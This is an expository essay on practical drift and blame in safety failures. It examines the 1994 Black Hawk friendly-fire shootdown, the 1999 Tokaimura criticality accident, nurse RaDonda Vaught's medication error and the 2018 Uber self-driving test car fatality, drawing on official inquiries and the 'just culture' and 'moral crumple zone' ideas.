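Scott Snook was an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a victim of friendly fire. In his book on the shootdown, *Friendly Fire* (2000), he defined practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (quoted by Princeton University Press). *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains the four stages of Snook's model, which depend on how closely the units rely on one another at the time and whether people follow the written rules or the demands of the task.

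In the design stage, planners imagine the worst case and write rules for units that must coordinate tightly because one unit's action immediately affects whether another's is safe. In the second stage, the units begin work under these rules, but on an ordinary day they hardly affect one another. Much of the procedure takes effort and brings no visible benefit, so this stage does not last.

People then adapt the procedure to their own tasks. This arrangement is stable because the local methods suit the loosely connected daily work, and each day without trouble makes them more habitual. In the final stage, a rare event suddenly requires tight coordination, but each unit follows its own local practice while assuming that the others are following the written rules.

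The trip to Irbil was such an event. On most days the helicopters stayed near the border, so it made little difference that they used a different code or had a different controller. On 14 April they were deep in the zone, ahead of fighters whose pilots expected it to be empty. Rasmussen's model explains why people take shortcuts that save effort or money. Snook added that people assume others are keeping to the rules. The same assumption misleads the third crew in the four-barrier example.

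The operation had logged more than 50,000 flight hours in over 1,000 days without a major accident, but the arrangement that failed was tested only on days when helicopters were deep in the zone before the sweep. Even 20 such days without a disaster would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a 14% chance of disaster on each one.

Snook built his theory from a single accident, and Bisbey found in 2014 that direct empirical research on practical drift was still lacking. The theory fits some parts of this case better than others. The pilots moved away from a written duty to report, but the AWACS crews had no written procedure for handling helicopters that they could abandon. The operations plan dated from July 1991. Two months later, most of the ground forces left, along with the post responsible for coordinating helicopter flights with other flights. Part of the gap between rules and practice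 therefore opened because nobody updated the plan to reflect these changes before the shootdown.

### Leveson's control analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives more weight to such failures at the top. She and her colleagues treat the military organisation as a series of control loops, from the pilots up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each level must keep the one below it within safe limits, and it needs feedback to do so.

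Snook attributed the failure to hand over the helicopters to a broken computer terminal, which had kept the en-route and zone controllers from sitting side by side as usual. Leveson and colleagues reply that the en-route controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat together. If they are right, repairing the terminal would not have changed that practice.

At headquarters, the commander had no formal system for checking whether people were following procedures. He relied on what he saw as an F-16 pilot and as a passenger on Black Hawk flights, where the AWACS seemed to be monitoring the helicopters well. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

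Some warnings did reach the staff. In October 1993 helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. They got new radios only after the shootdown. Eflein cites testimony that the operations officer was once aboard a Black Hawk when its equipment warned of a radar lock. The F-15 squadron had also once intercepted a Russian aircraft that was not on its flight sheet. The pilots identified it correctly and then protested at meetings that headquarters had known about the flight.

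Staffing and training decisions added to the problem. The commander asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but his superior said none could be spared. The AWACS controllers were working together for the first time that day. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions. Some members missed it, and it used old maps and a list of friendly aircraft that left out Black Hawks. Two experienced instructors were on board to explain local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

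This list was compiled in hindsight, so its length does not show that any one correction would have saved the helicopters. The radio complaints are better evidence than most of the list because pilots identified the danger and asked for a remedy six months before anyone died. Neither the controllers nor the pilots could see how their habits combined, which is a reason for higher command to monitor local adaptations whether Snook or Leveson is right about the terminal.

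### Who was held to account

The military investigated 14 officers. According to GAO, only the AWACS senior director stood trial, and the court-martial acquitted him. Another officer received a letter of reprimand as a formal punishment without trial. Nine received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no adverse action. Both pilots were among those reprimanded. The commander received an admonition and moved to a post without command.

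Two separate Air Force commands handled the cases. Investigators in the AWACS officers' case took new testimony and flew in an AWACS. The inquiry into the pilots and headquarters officers relied on the accident board's evidence, and the officer in charge of the inquiry commanded the pilots' wing. He charged the wingman with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but the Air Force dropped the charges after a hearing. GAO found that the process complied with military law. It saw no evidence of improper influence from above, but could not rule out such influence because the Department of Defense would not let GAO interview the officers who had decided the cases.

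In August 1995, 16 months after the shootdown and six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force Chief of Staff reviewed the personnel records. He found that several performance evaluations did not reflect the officers' failure to meet Air Force standards. He wrote critical evaluations of seven officers, disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years, and restricted three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

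### Whether many causes excuse each person

The accident board traced a chain of events from unclear guidance at headquarters to the lead pilot's misidentification of the helicopters. One Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes. Because so many people had contributed to the shootdown, almost everyone could blame someone else.

The inquiry into the AWACS crew advised against homicide charges because the crew could not have foreseen the pilots' misidentification. The officer who heard the wingman's case recommended dismissing it because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The accident board did not treat the pilots' failure to report to the Airborne Command Element as a significant cause, because the officer in that role was already listening. That officer testified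 that he had not intervened because he had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. Each argument has some force, but together they leave nobody responsible for confirming the target before firing.

The National Interest's *Tragedy* draws on Steve Davies and Doug Dildy's book about the F-15 and argues that the Air Force failed to blame the people who caused the deaths. On this view, the pilots failed at a basic professional duty, recognising an enemy aircraft by sight.

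GAO's interviews support part of this criticism. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored orders from an Airborne Command Element to break off an interception. The director of operations then told the squadron's representative that such orders were final. Several officials saw no reason for haste on 14 April. The ground-based mission director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel.

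The commander suggested that the pilots had rushed out of rivalry, because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after them and F-16 pilots had the operation's only previous fighter kill. He was himself under investigation, so he had an interest in directing attention to the pilots. The pilots' accounts also need caution. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said his first Mode IV query had received a friendly response. Nine days later, he told the board that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly.

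Other people's mistakes can excuse a person's ignorance but not a failure to act on what that person knew. The pilots had no way of knowing about the exception for helicopters, so it was reasonable for them to expect an empty zone. But the wingman knew he had not identified the helicopters and could have said so in a few words. He told GAO that, in hindsight, they should have made another pass. The en-route controller knew that friendly helicopters had gone into the zone, and headquarters had known for months that fighters were locking onto friendly helicopters. One person's fault does not cancel another's, but their shares of blame need not be equal, because they had different information and different amounts of time.

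GAO thought it difficult to predict whether a direct call to the Airborne Command Element would have changed the outcome. It is therefore uncertain whether the lack of a call contributed to the deaths, but the pilots still had a duty to make it.

### Changes after the shootdown

Corrective measures began within a day. Commanders tightened the rules for attacking helicopters and put Black Hawk flight times on the Air Tasking Order. Crews had to confirm aloud that their Mode IV signal worked before entering the zone. The Black Hawks received radios that could reach the fighters and white stripes on their rotor blades. An F-15 pilot joined the headquarters staff. The Air Force retrained and recertified all its AWACS crews by October 1994 and had increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996.

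Some of these measures gave people information they had lacked, while others added steps that crews could again come to see as unnecessary. Bisbey warns that organisations tend to overcorrect after a failure by adding procedures, which widens the gap between written rules and everyday work and restarts the drift. An Air Force team made about 140 recommendations in September 1994, and a review of Operation Provide Comfort in October 1995 added 166 more.

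## The Tokaimura fuel plant, where the written procedure itself changed

In northern Iraq, practice moved away from written rules that stayed much the same. At a uranium plant in Tokaimura, a village about 120 km north-east of Tokyo, managers rewrote the company's manual to match a shortcut workers were already taking, without getting the regulator's approval. On 30 September 1999, a crew took a further shortcut that even the new manual didn't allow and set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them.

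The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. It mostly processed uranium for ordinary power stations, but occasionally made small quantities of more highly enriched uranium for Joyo, an experimental reactor. Workers did this largely by hand, weighing powder, dissolving it in acid and carrying the liquid in buckets. No automatic controller or display misled them, and NRC (2000), the US nuclear regulator, found that no equipment failure contributed to the accident. The effect of missing knowledge is therefore easier to see here than in a highly automated plant.

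### Why the approved equipment was tall and narrow

A nucleus of uranium-235 that absorbs a neutron can split and release two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some escape from the material. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and sustains itself if it is exactly 1, a state called criticality.

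Putting more uranium in one place raises *k*. So does enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7% to between 3 and 5% for most power stations and 18.8% for Joyo. Water in a solution also raises *k* by slowing the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split nuclei, and water around a vessel raises it by reflecting escaping neutrons back in.

A tall, narrow vessel lowers *k* by letting more neutrons escape. Forty litres of liquid would be about 25 cm deep in a cylinder 45 cm across. In a cylinder 15 cm across, the same liquid would be 2.3 metres deep and have about 60% more surface area.

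*The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (Clefs CEA, 2001), from the French atomic energy agency, explains that the approved dissolving equipment was too narrow for criticality however much uranium it held. The storage column also had a safe shape. The precipitation tank, used later in the process to turn solution back into a solid, was 45 cm wide and had a cooling-water jacket. It was safe only if workers put in no more than one batch, or 2.4 kg of uranium. Moving work from the column to the tank therefore replaced a physical safeguard with a rule that workers had to remember and obey.

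### How the procedure changed

The approved process did not suit the order. Joyo's owner, a state corporation then called PNC, wanted the solution in uniform 40-litre lots, so that one quality test would cover a whole lot. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, published by a group critical of nuclear power, reports that PNC asked for this after the plant had passed its safety review, which had not covered the blending. The official inquiry's findings, in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), put the uranium in one lot at about 14.5 kg, six times the batch limit. JCO at first blended the batches in several small steel cans. In the 1990s it began mixing them in the storage column, whose narrow shape kept even an excessive quantity safe.

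Workers had also started dissolving the powder in steel buckets instead of the approved tank. *Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Tokai-mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000), by a US Energy Department delegation, dates this to 1986, while Clefs CEA dates it to 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*, the buckets cut a three-hour job to 30 minutes. Hiroyuki Ogawa, the head of manufacturing, said he had seen workers use them for four or five years. He admitted the company knew it would not get formal approval for the buckets, but the danger he described was toxic fumes.

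The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) gives November 1996 as the date when JCO added the use of buckets to its own manual. This let the company avoid submitting an application that managers expected the regulator to reject. The NRC found that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the revision without review by the safety management division.

Other accounts suggest that some safety staff had agreed to the practice. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident* (Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues) reports that JCO's Safety Committee examined the working methods in 1995 and found no danger of criticality. Clefs CEA also says the company's safety group approved the buckets, but the US delegation was told of no surviving record of a committee review of the revised procedure. The accounts are compatible if the committee accepted the practice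 and nobody then sent the new text to the safety division. JCO's rules did not require that division's approval. A company with a working management-of-change system would have had specialists assess the hazard before adopting the new method.

Even the revised manual did not allow the last change, which was to mix the solution in the precipitation tank instead of the column. Mixing in the column took a long time, and filling the small shipping containers from it was hard work, while the tank had a mechanical stirrer. According to Clefs CEA, the crew's supervisor asked a production engineer about using the tank, and the engineer saw no need to consult the safety managers, whose opinion was optional. Tsuchiya and colleagues write that an expert told the crew it was safe, apparently thinking the work involved the weaker uranium. Kobayashi and Tamura, in *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon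 of nuclear fission*, describe an oral agreement the day before the accident by someone who misunderstood the concentration of the solution. None of these accounts suggests that the person who agreed recognised the danger.

### Seven batches in the wrong tank

On 29 September the crew poured four batches into the tank. These contained about 9.6 kg of uranium, four times the limit, but the solution did not become critical. The crew resumed the next morning. At about 10:35, as one man held a funnel and another poured in the seventh batch, the solution became critical, with about 16.6 kg of uranium in the tank. One of the men saw a blue flash, and the radiation alarms sounded.

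Hisashi Ouchi, aged 35, died that December, and Masato Shinohara, aged 40, died the following April. The third member of the crew, who was a few metres away, survived. The reaction continued for about 20 hours. The village did not tell people within 350 metres to leave until 3 pm, and that night the prefecture advised about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors. JCO employees stopped the reaction by breaking a pipe and draining the tank's water jacket, which let more neutrons escape. Twenty-four of them received measurable doses of radiation. The Nuclear Safety Commission concluded that the radiation had no significant effect on the health of local residents.

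### What the crew had learned about chain reactions

JCO officials told the US delegation that workers learned the mass limits but "are not trained on consequences of criticality". The delegation concluded that the workers would not have known why the limits mattered to their own safety. JCO had not posted the limits for different levels of enrichment, and Clefs CEA reports that the plant had no criticality expert.

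The crew's experience made the gap worse. All three had worked for JCO for at least ten years, but two had never run this process and the third had only a few months' experience of it. They were used to uranium enriched to no more than 5%, for which Clefs CEA gives a limit of 16 kg. That amount contains at most 0.8 kg of uranium-235, while the 16.6 kg they put in the tank contained about 3.1 kg.

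Workers also told investigators that they expected no trouble from putting about 16 kg in the tank because the same amount had gone into the storage column in 1995 and 1996. Those earlier runs showed only that the column was safe. The designers had made it narrow to prevent a chain reaction, but the crew knew it mainly as an inconvenient place to mix liquid.

The workers' choice made sense given what they knew. They said that conditions in the building were bad and that they wanted to finish quickly so that newcomers joining in October could learn the job from its first stage. The NRC describes pressure to meet the order schedule, although the Los Angeles Times reports that delivery was not due until 30 November.

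Nuke Info Tokyo doubts the claim at the trial that nobody at JCO knew anything about criticality, and the defendants had a reason to plead ignorance. But it is hard to believe that two men would have leaned over the tank if they had understood the danger, and the crew had asked for advice before using it. The NRC judged that basic training would in all likelihood have prevented the accident, and such training would have been useful to the person who told the crew to go ahead as well as to the crew.

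### An accident that the licence had ruled out

JCO's licence application included an analysis that found a criticality accident was not credible. Japan's Science and Technology Agency reviewed the analysis, agreed, and on that basis decided that JCO did not need a criticality alarm or an emergency plan for such an accident. The US delegation believed that the conclusion had depended heavily on workers obeying the procedures and limits. The agency had therefore relied on workers following the procedure when it waived protections that would be needed if they didn't.

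The agency last fully inspected JCO in 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby in 1997, it decided not to inspect JCO because the company had reported no incidents. Inspectors on a new monthly patrol visited the building twice in 1998 and 1999, but no work was under way either time. The Nuclear Safety Commission criticised the original licensing review for concentrating on equipment design and paying too little attention to how people would operate the equipment.

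### When managers make a departure official

When operators drift from a procedure on their own, a supervisor can still detect it by comparing their work with the manual. JCO's revised manual allowed the buckets, so an internal auditor who watched a worker dissolve uranium in one could have recorded that the worker was following company procedure. After the revision, using the precipitation tank looked like one more adjustment to a method the company had already adjusted, although that method no longer matched the licensed process. In the case of Alaska Airlines flight 261, the regulator had at least agreed to the longer maintenance intervals. JCO's regulator had never seen the revised manual, though it looked just as official.

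Tsuchiya and colleagues trace this habit to *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continual improvement by everyone from workers to top managers. At JCO, workers often changed a method first and managers revised the manual afterwards. The improvement drives were meant to lower costs and raise quality at a time when the company's sales were falling, from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998. JCO also cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. The Nuclear Safety Commission found it difficult to show how the cost-cutting had led to the accident, but suspected that it had weakened employees' ethical standards.

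Updating a manual to match good practice is sensible, but JCO made the mistake of updating its manual without a proper check by someone who understood criticality. Its unauthorised changes were not all equally dangerous. A bucket held only one batch, and Clefs CEA notes that even the precipitation tank would have been safe, with a large margin, if the crew had kept to 2.4 kg. But buckets let people carry the solution to any vessel, whereas the approved equipment pumped it into the storage column.

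### The convictions

JCO and six of its employees pleaded guilty in the first criminal case in Japan over a nuclear accident. The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003) reports the verdicts of the Mito District Court on 3 March 2003. Kenzo Koshijima, the former head of the plant, received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for five years, and a fine of 500,000 yen for professional negligence resulting in death. The other five received suspended sentences of two to three years. The court held that the defendants had acted illegally by failing to ensure workers had proper safety training. It fined the company 1 million yen, half for breaking the law on nuclear materials and half for breaking workplace safety law.

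The defence argued that the government had inspected the plant badly and that PNC had made unreasonable demands. The presiding judge, Hideyuki Suzuki, called the complaint about supervision "just a shift of blame". But he also said that heavy penalties would make no sense, because JCO's past and present executives were equally responsible for the inadequate procedures. Other people's failures thus reduced the sentences without excusing the defendants, which leaves a gap in accountability if those others never have to answer for their part. Nuke Info Tokyo complained that the court had not called the PNC official who requested the uniform lots, or the government officials responsible for reviewing and supervising the plant. According to VOA, Japanese public interest groups thought the sentences too lenient.

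### Changes to the law

The regulator revoked JCO's licence in 2000. The government had already amended the law on nuclear materials to require periodic inspections of fuel-processing plants and checks that operators followed their safety rules. A separate law strengthened preparations for nuclear emergencies. The Nuclear Safety Commission also recommended unannounced inspections. For vessels whose shape did not prevent criticality, it recommended limiting volume as well as mass, so that safety would depend less on workers counting batches correctly. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Few Safety Improvements Seen Since JCO Accident* objected that the commission's 103 proposals dealt only with symptoms.

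The chairman of the commission's inquiry acknowledged that its remedies could conflict. Stronger rules might discourage initiative, closer surveillance might damage morale, and holding people too strictly responsible might lead them to hide mistakes. He thought these conflicts could be resolved, but left most of that to future research.

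## A hospital nurse and a test-car operator who were prosecuted

After the Tokaimura accident, a court convicted both the company and six of its employees. In two later American cases, prosecutors charged only the operator. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave a patient the wrong drug in December 2017. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Both made serious mistakes while working under arrangements that their employers had chosen and could have changed.

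### How a nurse can override a medicine cabinet

Many hospital wards store drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, whose drawers stay locked until its computer releases them. Normally a doctor enters an order, a pharmacist checks it, and the drug appears on that patient's list at the cabinet for the nurse to select and take out. In override mode, the nurse can search a much larger stock and take a drug before any pharmacist has reviewed the order. Hospitals need this function because a patient who stops breathing cannot wait for a pharmacist. But it removes both the pharmacist's review and the short list that keeps drugs meant for other patients off the screen.

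Charlene Murphey, the patient in the Vanderbilt case, entered the hospital on 24 December with bleeding in the brain. The timeline comes from *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), by inspectors for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency. On 26 December Murphey was awake and alert, waiting for a scan, and asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. At 2:47 pm the cabinet system received an order for Versed, a sedative, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

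Vaught could not find Versed on Murphey's list. It was there under its generic name, midazolam, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022). She switched to override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug that appeared. The cabinet searched by generic name, so those letters brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the person conscious. She took it out at 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist had approved the right drug.

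She still had several chances to notice the error. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap carried the words "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Vecuronium came as a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught told the inspectors that she read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that she put the vial in a bag and wrote "Versed" on it. She injected the drug and left, and nobody monitored Murphey afterwards. Staff called for emergency help at 3:29. They restored Murphey's pulse, but she did not recover. When a colleague showed Vaught the vial, she told the doctors at once that she had given the wrong drug.

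### Whether the override was routine

Prosecutors called the override reckless and based the homicide charge partly on it. Vaught had told the state nursing board that overriding was everyday practice because an upgrade to the hospital's electronic records was causing delays at the cabinets. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days (Michigan Public, 2022). KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* quotes her as saying that a nurse could not get a bag of fluids without an override.

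Other nurses testified at the trial that they could use overrides to get past delays during the upgrade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error* (2026). The hospital's medication safety officer, however, testified that the cabinet problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. Both accounts could be true if nurses kept using overrides out of habit after the delays ended. But if Vaught's figure of 20 is right, something was still causing nurses to override in late December. The cabinets' records of each withdrawal should resolve this.

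Even if overrides were routine, that explains only why the nurse overrode the cabinet, not why she didn't read the label. A busy nurse who often overrides the cabinet for bags of fluids can still read the label on the next item. But the habit did matter, because when a warning appears on every override, including the harmless ones, a nurse soon learns nothing from it about the drug in front of her.

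### What the inspectors found at the hospital

Federal inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018, ten months after the death, to investigate a complaint. The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no guidance on how or how often to monitor patients who received one. The inspectors also found that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the causes of the error or added enough safeguards against overriding the cabinet for such drugs. They declared "immediate jeopardy", a serious and immediate threat to patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* reported that the inspectors' agency threatened to end, with effect from 9 December, the hospital's agreement with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient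 Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reported that the agency accepted a corrective plan on 29 November.

Vaught admitted the error within hours, but the hospital did not initially report it to regulators as required. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports that a doctor appears to have told the medical examiner's office that Murphey died from bleeding and that any medication error was hearsay.

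The hospital had removed vecuronium from the override list on 1 March 2018 but left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because staff might need it in an emergency. After the inspection, it also changed the search so that nurses had to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug. Nurses can still use their discretion to get one quickly in an emergency, but they are much less likely to pick one by accident when looking for a sedative.

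### Workarounds at the bedside

A barcode check might have caught the error before the injection. In such a check, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug, and a computer compares both with the order. The computer would have found no order for vecuronium. Vaught's lawyer told the jury that the floor had no scanner, according to NewsChannel 5's *Opening statements to begin in trial for former Vanderbilt nurse*. Hospital staff told the federal inspectors that scanning in radiology was still pending.

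Nurses also find ways round barcode scanners. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied the scanners at five hospitals for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, joined meetings and analysed records of overridden alerts. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs or belt rings, so they could scan a barcode without being with the patient. The causes included torn or smudged drug labels, wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed, flat batteries, weak wireless signals and emergencies. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the medications they charted.

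Those figures come from early equipment, and they do not show how many overrides were dangerous, since a nurse may rightly dismiss a false alert. A later study in Dutch hospitals, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors* (van der Veen et al., 2018), came closer to measuring the harm. Researchers watched nurses give 5,793 doses and found that the odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. The workarounds may not account for the whole difference, because a rushed shift could lead to both a workaround and an error.

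Scanning seems to reduce medication errors even though nurses sometimes bypass it. *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* (Poon et al., 2010) reports that, in a comparison of hospital units in Boston, non-timing errors occurred in 11.5% of doses without the technology and 6.8% with it. A hospital that finds many workarounds therefore has more reason to replace labels and batteries than to abandon the scanners.

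### What the test car detected

Vaught was in the loop, because Murphey would receive nothing until she acted. In Tempe, Vasquez was on the loop, because the car steered and braked by itself on a mapped route and she was there to take over if it failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

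| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and suppressed braking |
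| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions. It then treated her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane, and could not determine that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this situation using motorised dummies on a closed course.

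Uber's engineers added the one-second braking delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce its force.

When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, which this design did not allow, would not have stopped the car in time but would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and the software limited how sharply braking could increase.

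The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

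### What the operator was doing

Video showed that Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the collision.

Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account was playing a television talent show throughout the trip. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Her lawyers later said instead, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. She was not watching the road in either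 version, but being distracted by work messages is morally different from watching a talent show, because the employer may have helped to create the distraction.

The job also made inattention likely. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and the fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB noted that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means failing to monitor a machine closely enough and is related to automation bias.

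### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez became a sole operator in October, about five months before the crash.

If a second person had looked away as often as Vasquez did, but independently of her, both would have been looking away at once about 12% of the time, compared with 34% for Vasquez alone. Uber's second operator had a laptop to attend to, so this overstates how much monitoring the company lost by using one operator. But a colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder to stream a programme.

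Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because most reviews followed a report, the total is a poor measure of how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

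The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. By law the board does not assign blame, so the distinction between probable cause and contributing factors does not rank the parties by guilt.

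### Who answered in court

| | Vanderbilt | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator controlled | Whether to override, whether to read the label, and whether to stay with the patient | Where to look, whether to use a phone, and when to take over |
| What the employer controlled | The override list, the cabinet's search settings, scanners in radiology and rules for monitoring patients | The software, the Volvo's emergency braking, the number of operators and the camera checks |
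| Outcome for the operator | Conviction for negligent homicide and neglect of an impaired adult, three years' probation, and loss of job and licence | Guilty plea to endangerment and three years' supervised probation |
| Outcome for the employer | No criminal charge, a settlement with the family and a federal corrective plan | No criminal charge, a settlement with the family and suspension of its testing in Arizona |

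Prosecutors decided on Uber first. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter of 4 March 2019. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. The decision ended the conflict of interest, so the case went back to the first office. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* dates the negligent homicide charge against Vasquez to September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, which a court could later reduce from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

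In Nashville, prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 the jury convicted her of the lesser offence of negligent homicide. Her lawyer had called the case "a musical chairs game of blame", saying that everyone but Vaught had avoided it. An investigator for the prosecution testified that the hospital bore a heavy share of the responsibility.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone": people hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system over which that person had limited control. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France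 flight 447.

The idea fits Tempe well in one respect. Uber's braking design relied on operators to handle every emergency, though the company seldom checked whether they were paying attention. This meant that the operator would look responsible if she failed. But Vasquez could control where she looked, and Vaught had full control over whether she read the vial, so neither was blameless. Elish's argument is stronger as a criticism of how the legal consequences fell than as a defence of either operator. Each had a few seconds or minutes to prevent a death, while her employer had months to make that death less likely.

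Responsibility is easier to divide in civil court than in criminal court. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and killed a pedestrian. The jury assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Criminal prosecutors can charge more than one party, but they cannot assign each a percentage of the responsibility. In December 2019, a car using Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case of its kind.

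### Where a just culture draws the line

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine often recommend a "just culture", an idea associated with the psychologist James Reason and the engineer David Marx. Such an organisation protects people who make honest errors and punishes those who act recklessly. Marx adds an intermediate category, at-risk behaviour, in which someone takes a shortcut without recognising the danger or in the mistaken belief that it is justified. He recommends consoling people who make errors, coaching those who take shortcuts and disciplining those who are reckless. Reason proposed a substitution test, in which the person judging an act considers whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation.

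Vaught's override probably passes that test, if the nurses' testimony is right. Her failure to read the label is harder to excuse, since most nurses who use the override do read labels, but it still looks more like inattention than conscious risk-taking. The jury seems to have drawn a similar distinction. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that he or she should have noticed. Vaught's homicide conviction was therefore for the kind of conduct that a just culture protects.

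Vaught could still have lost her job if she had been protected from prosecution. Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained and worked with her and plans to defend nurses in similar cases, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he would have fired her and that the nursing board should have acted immediately.

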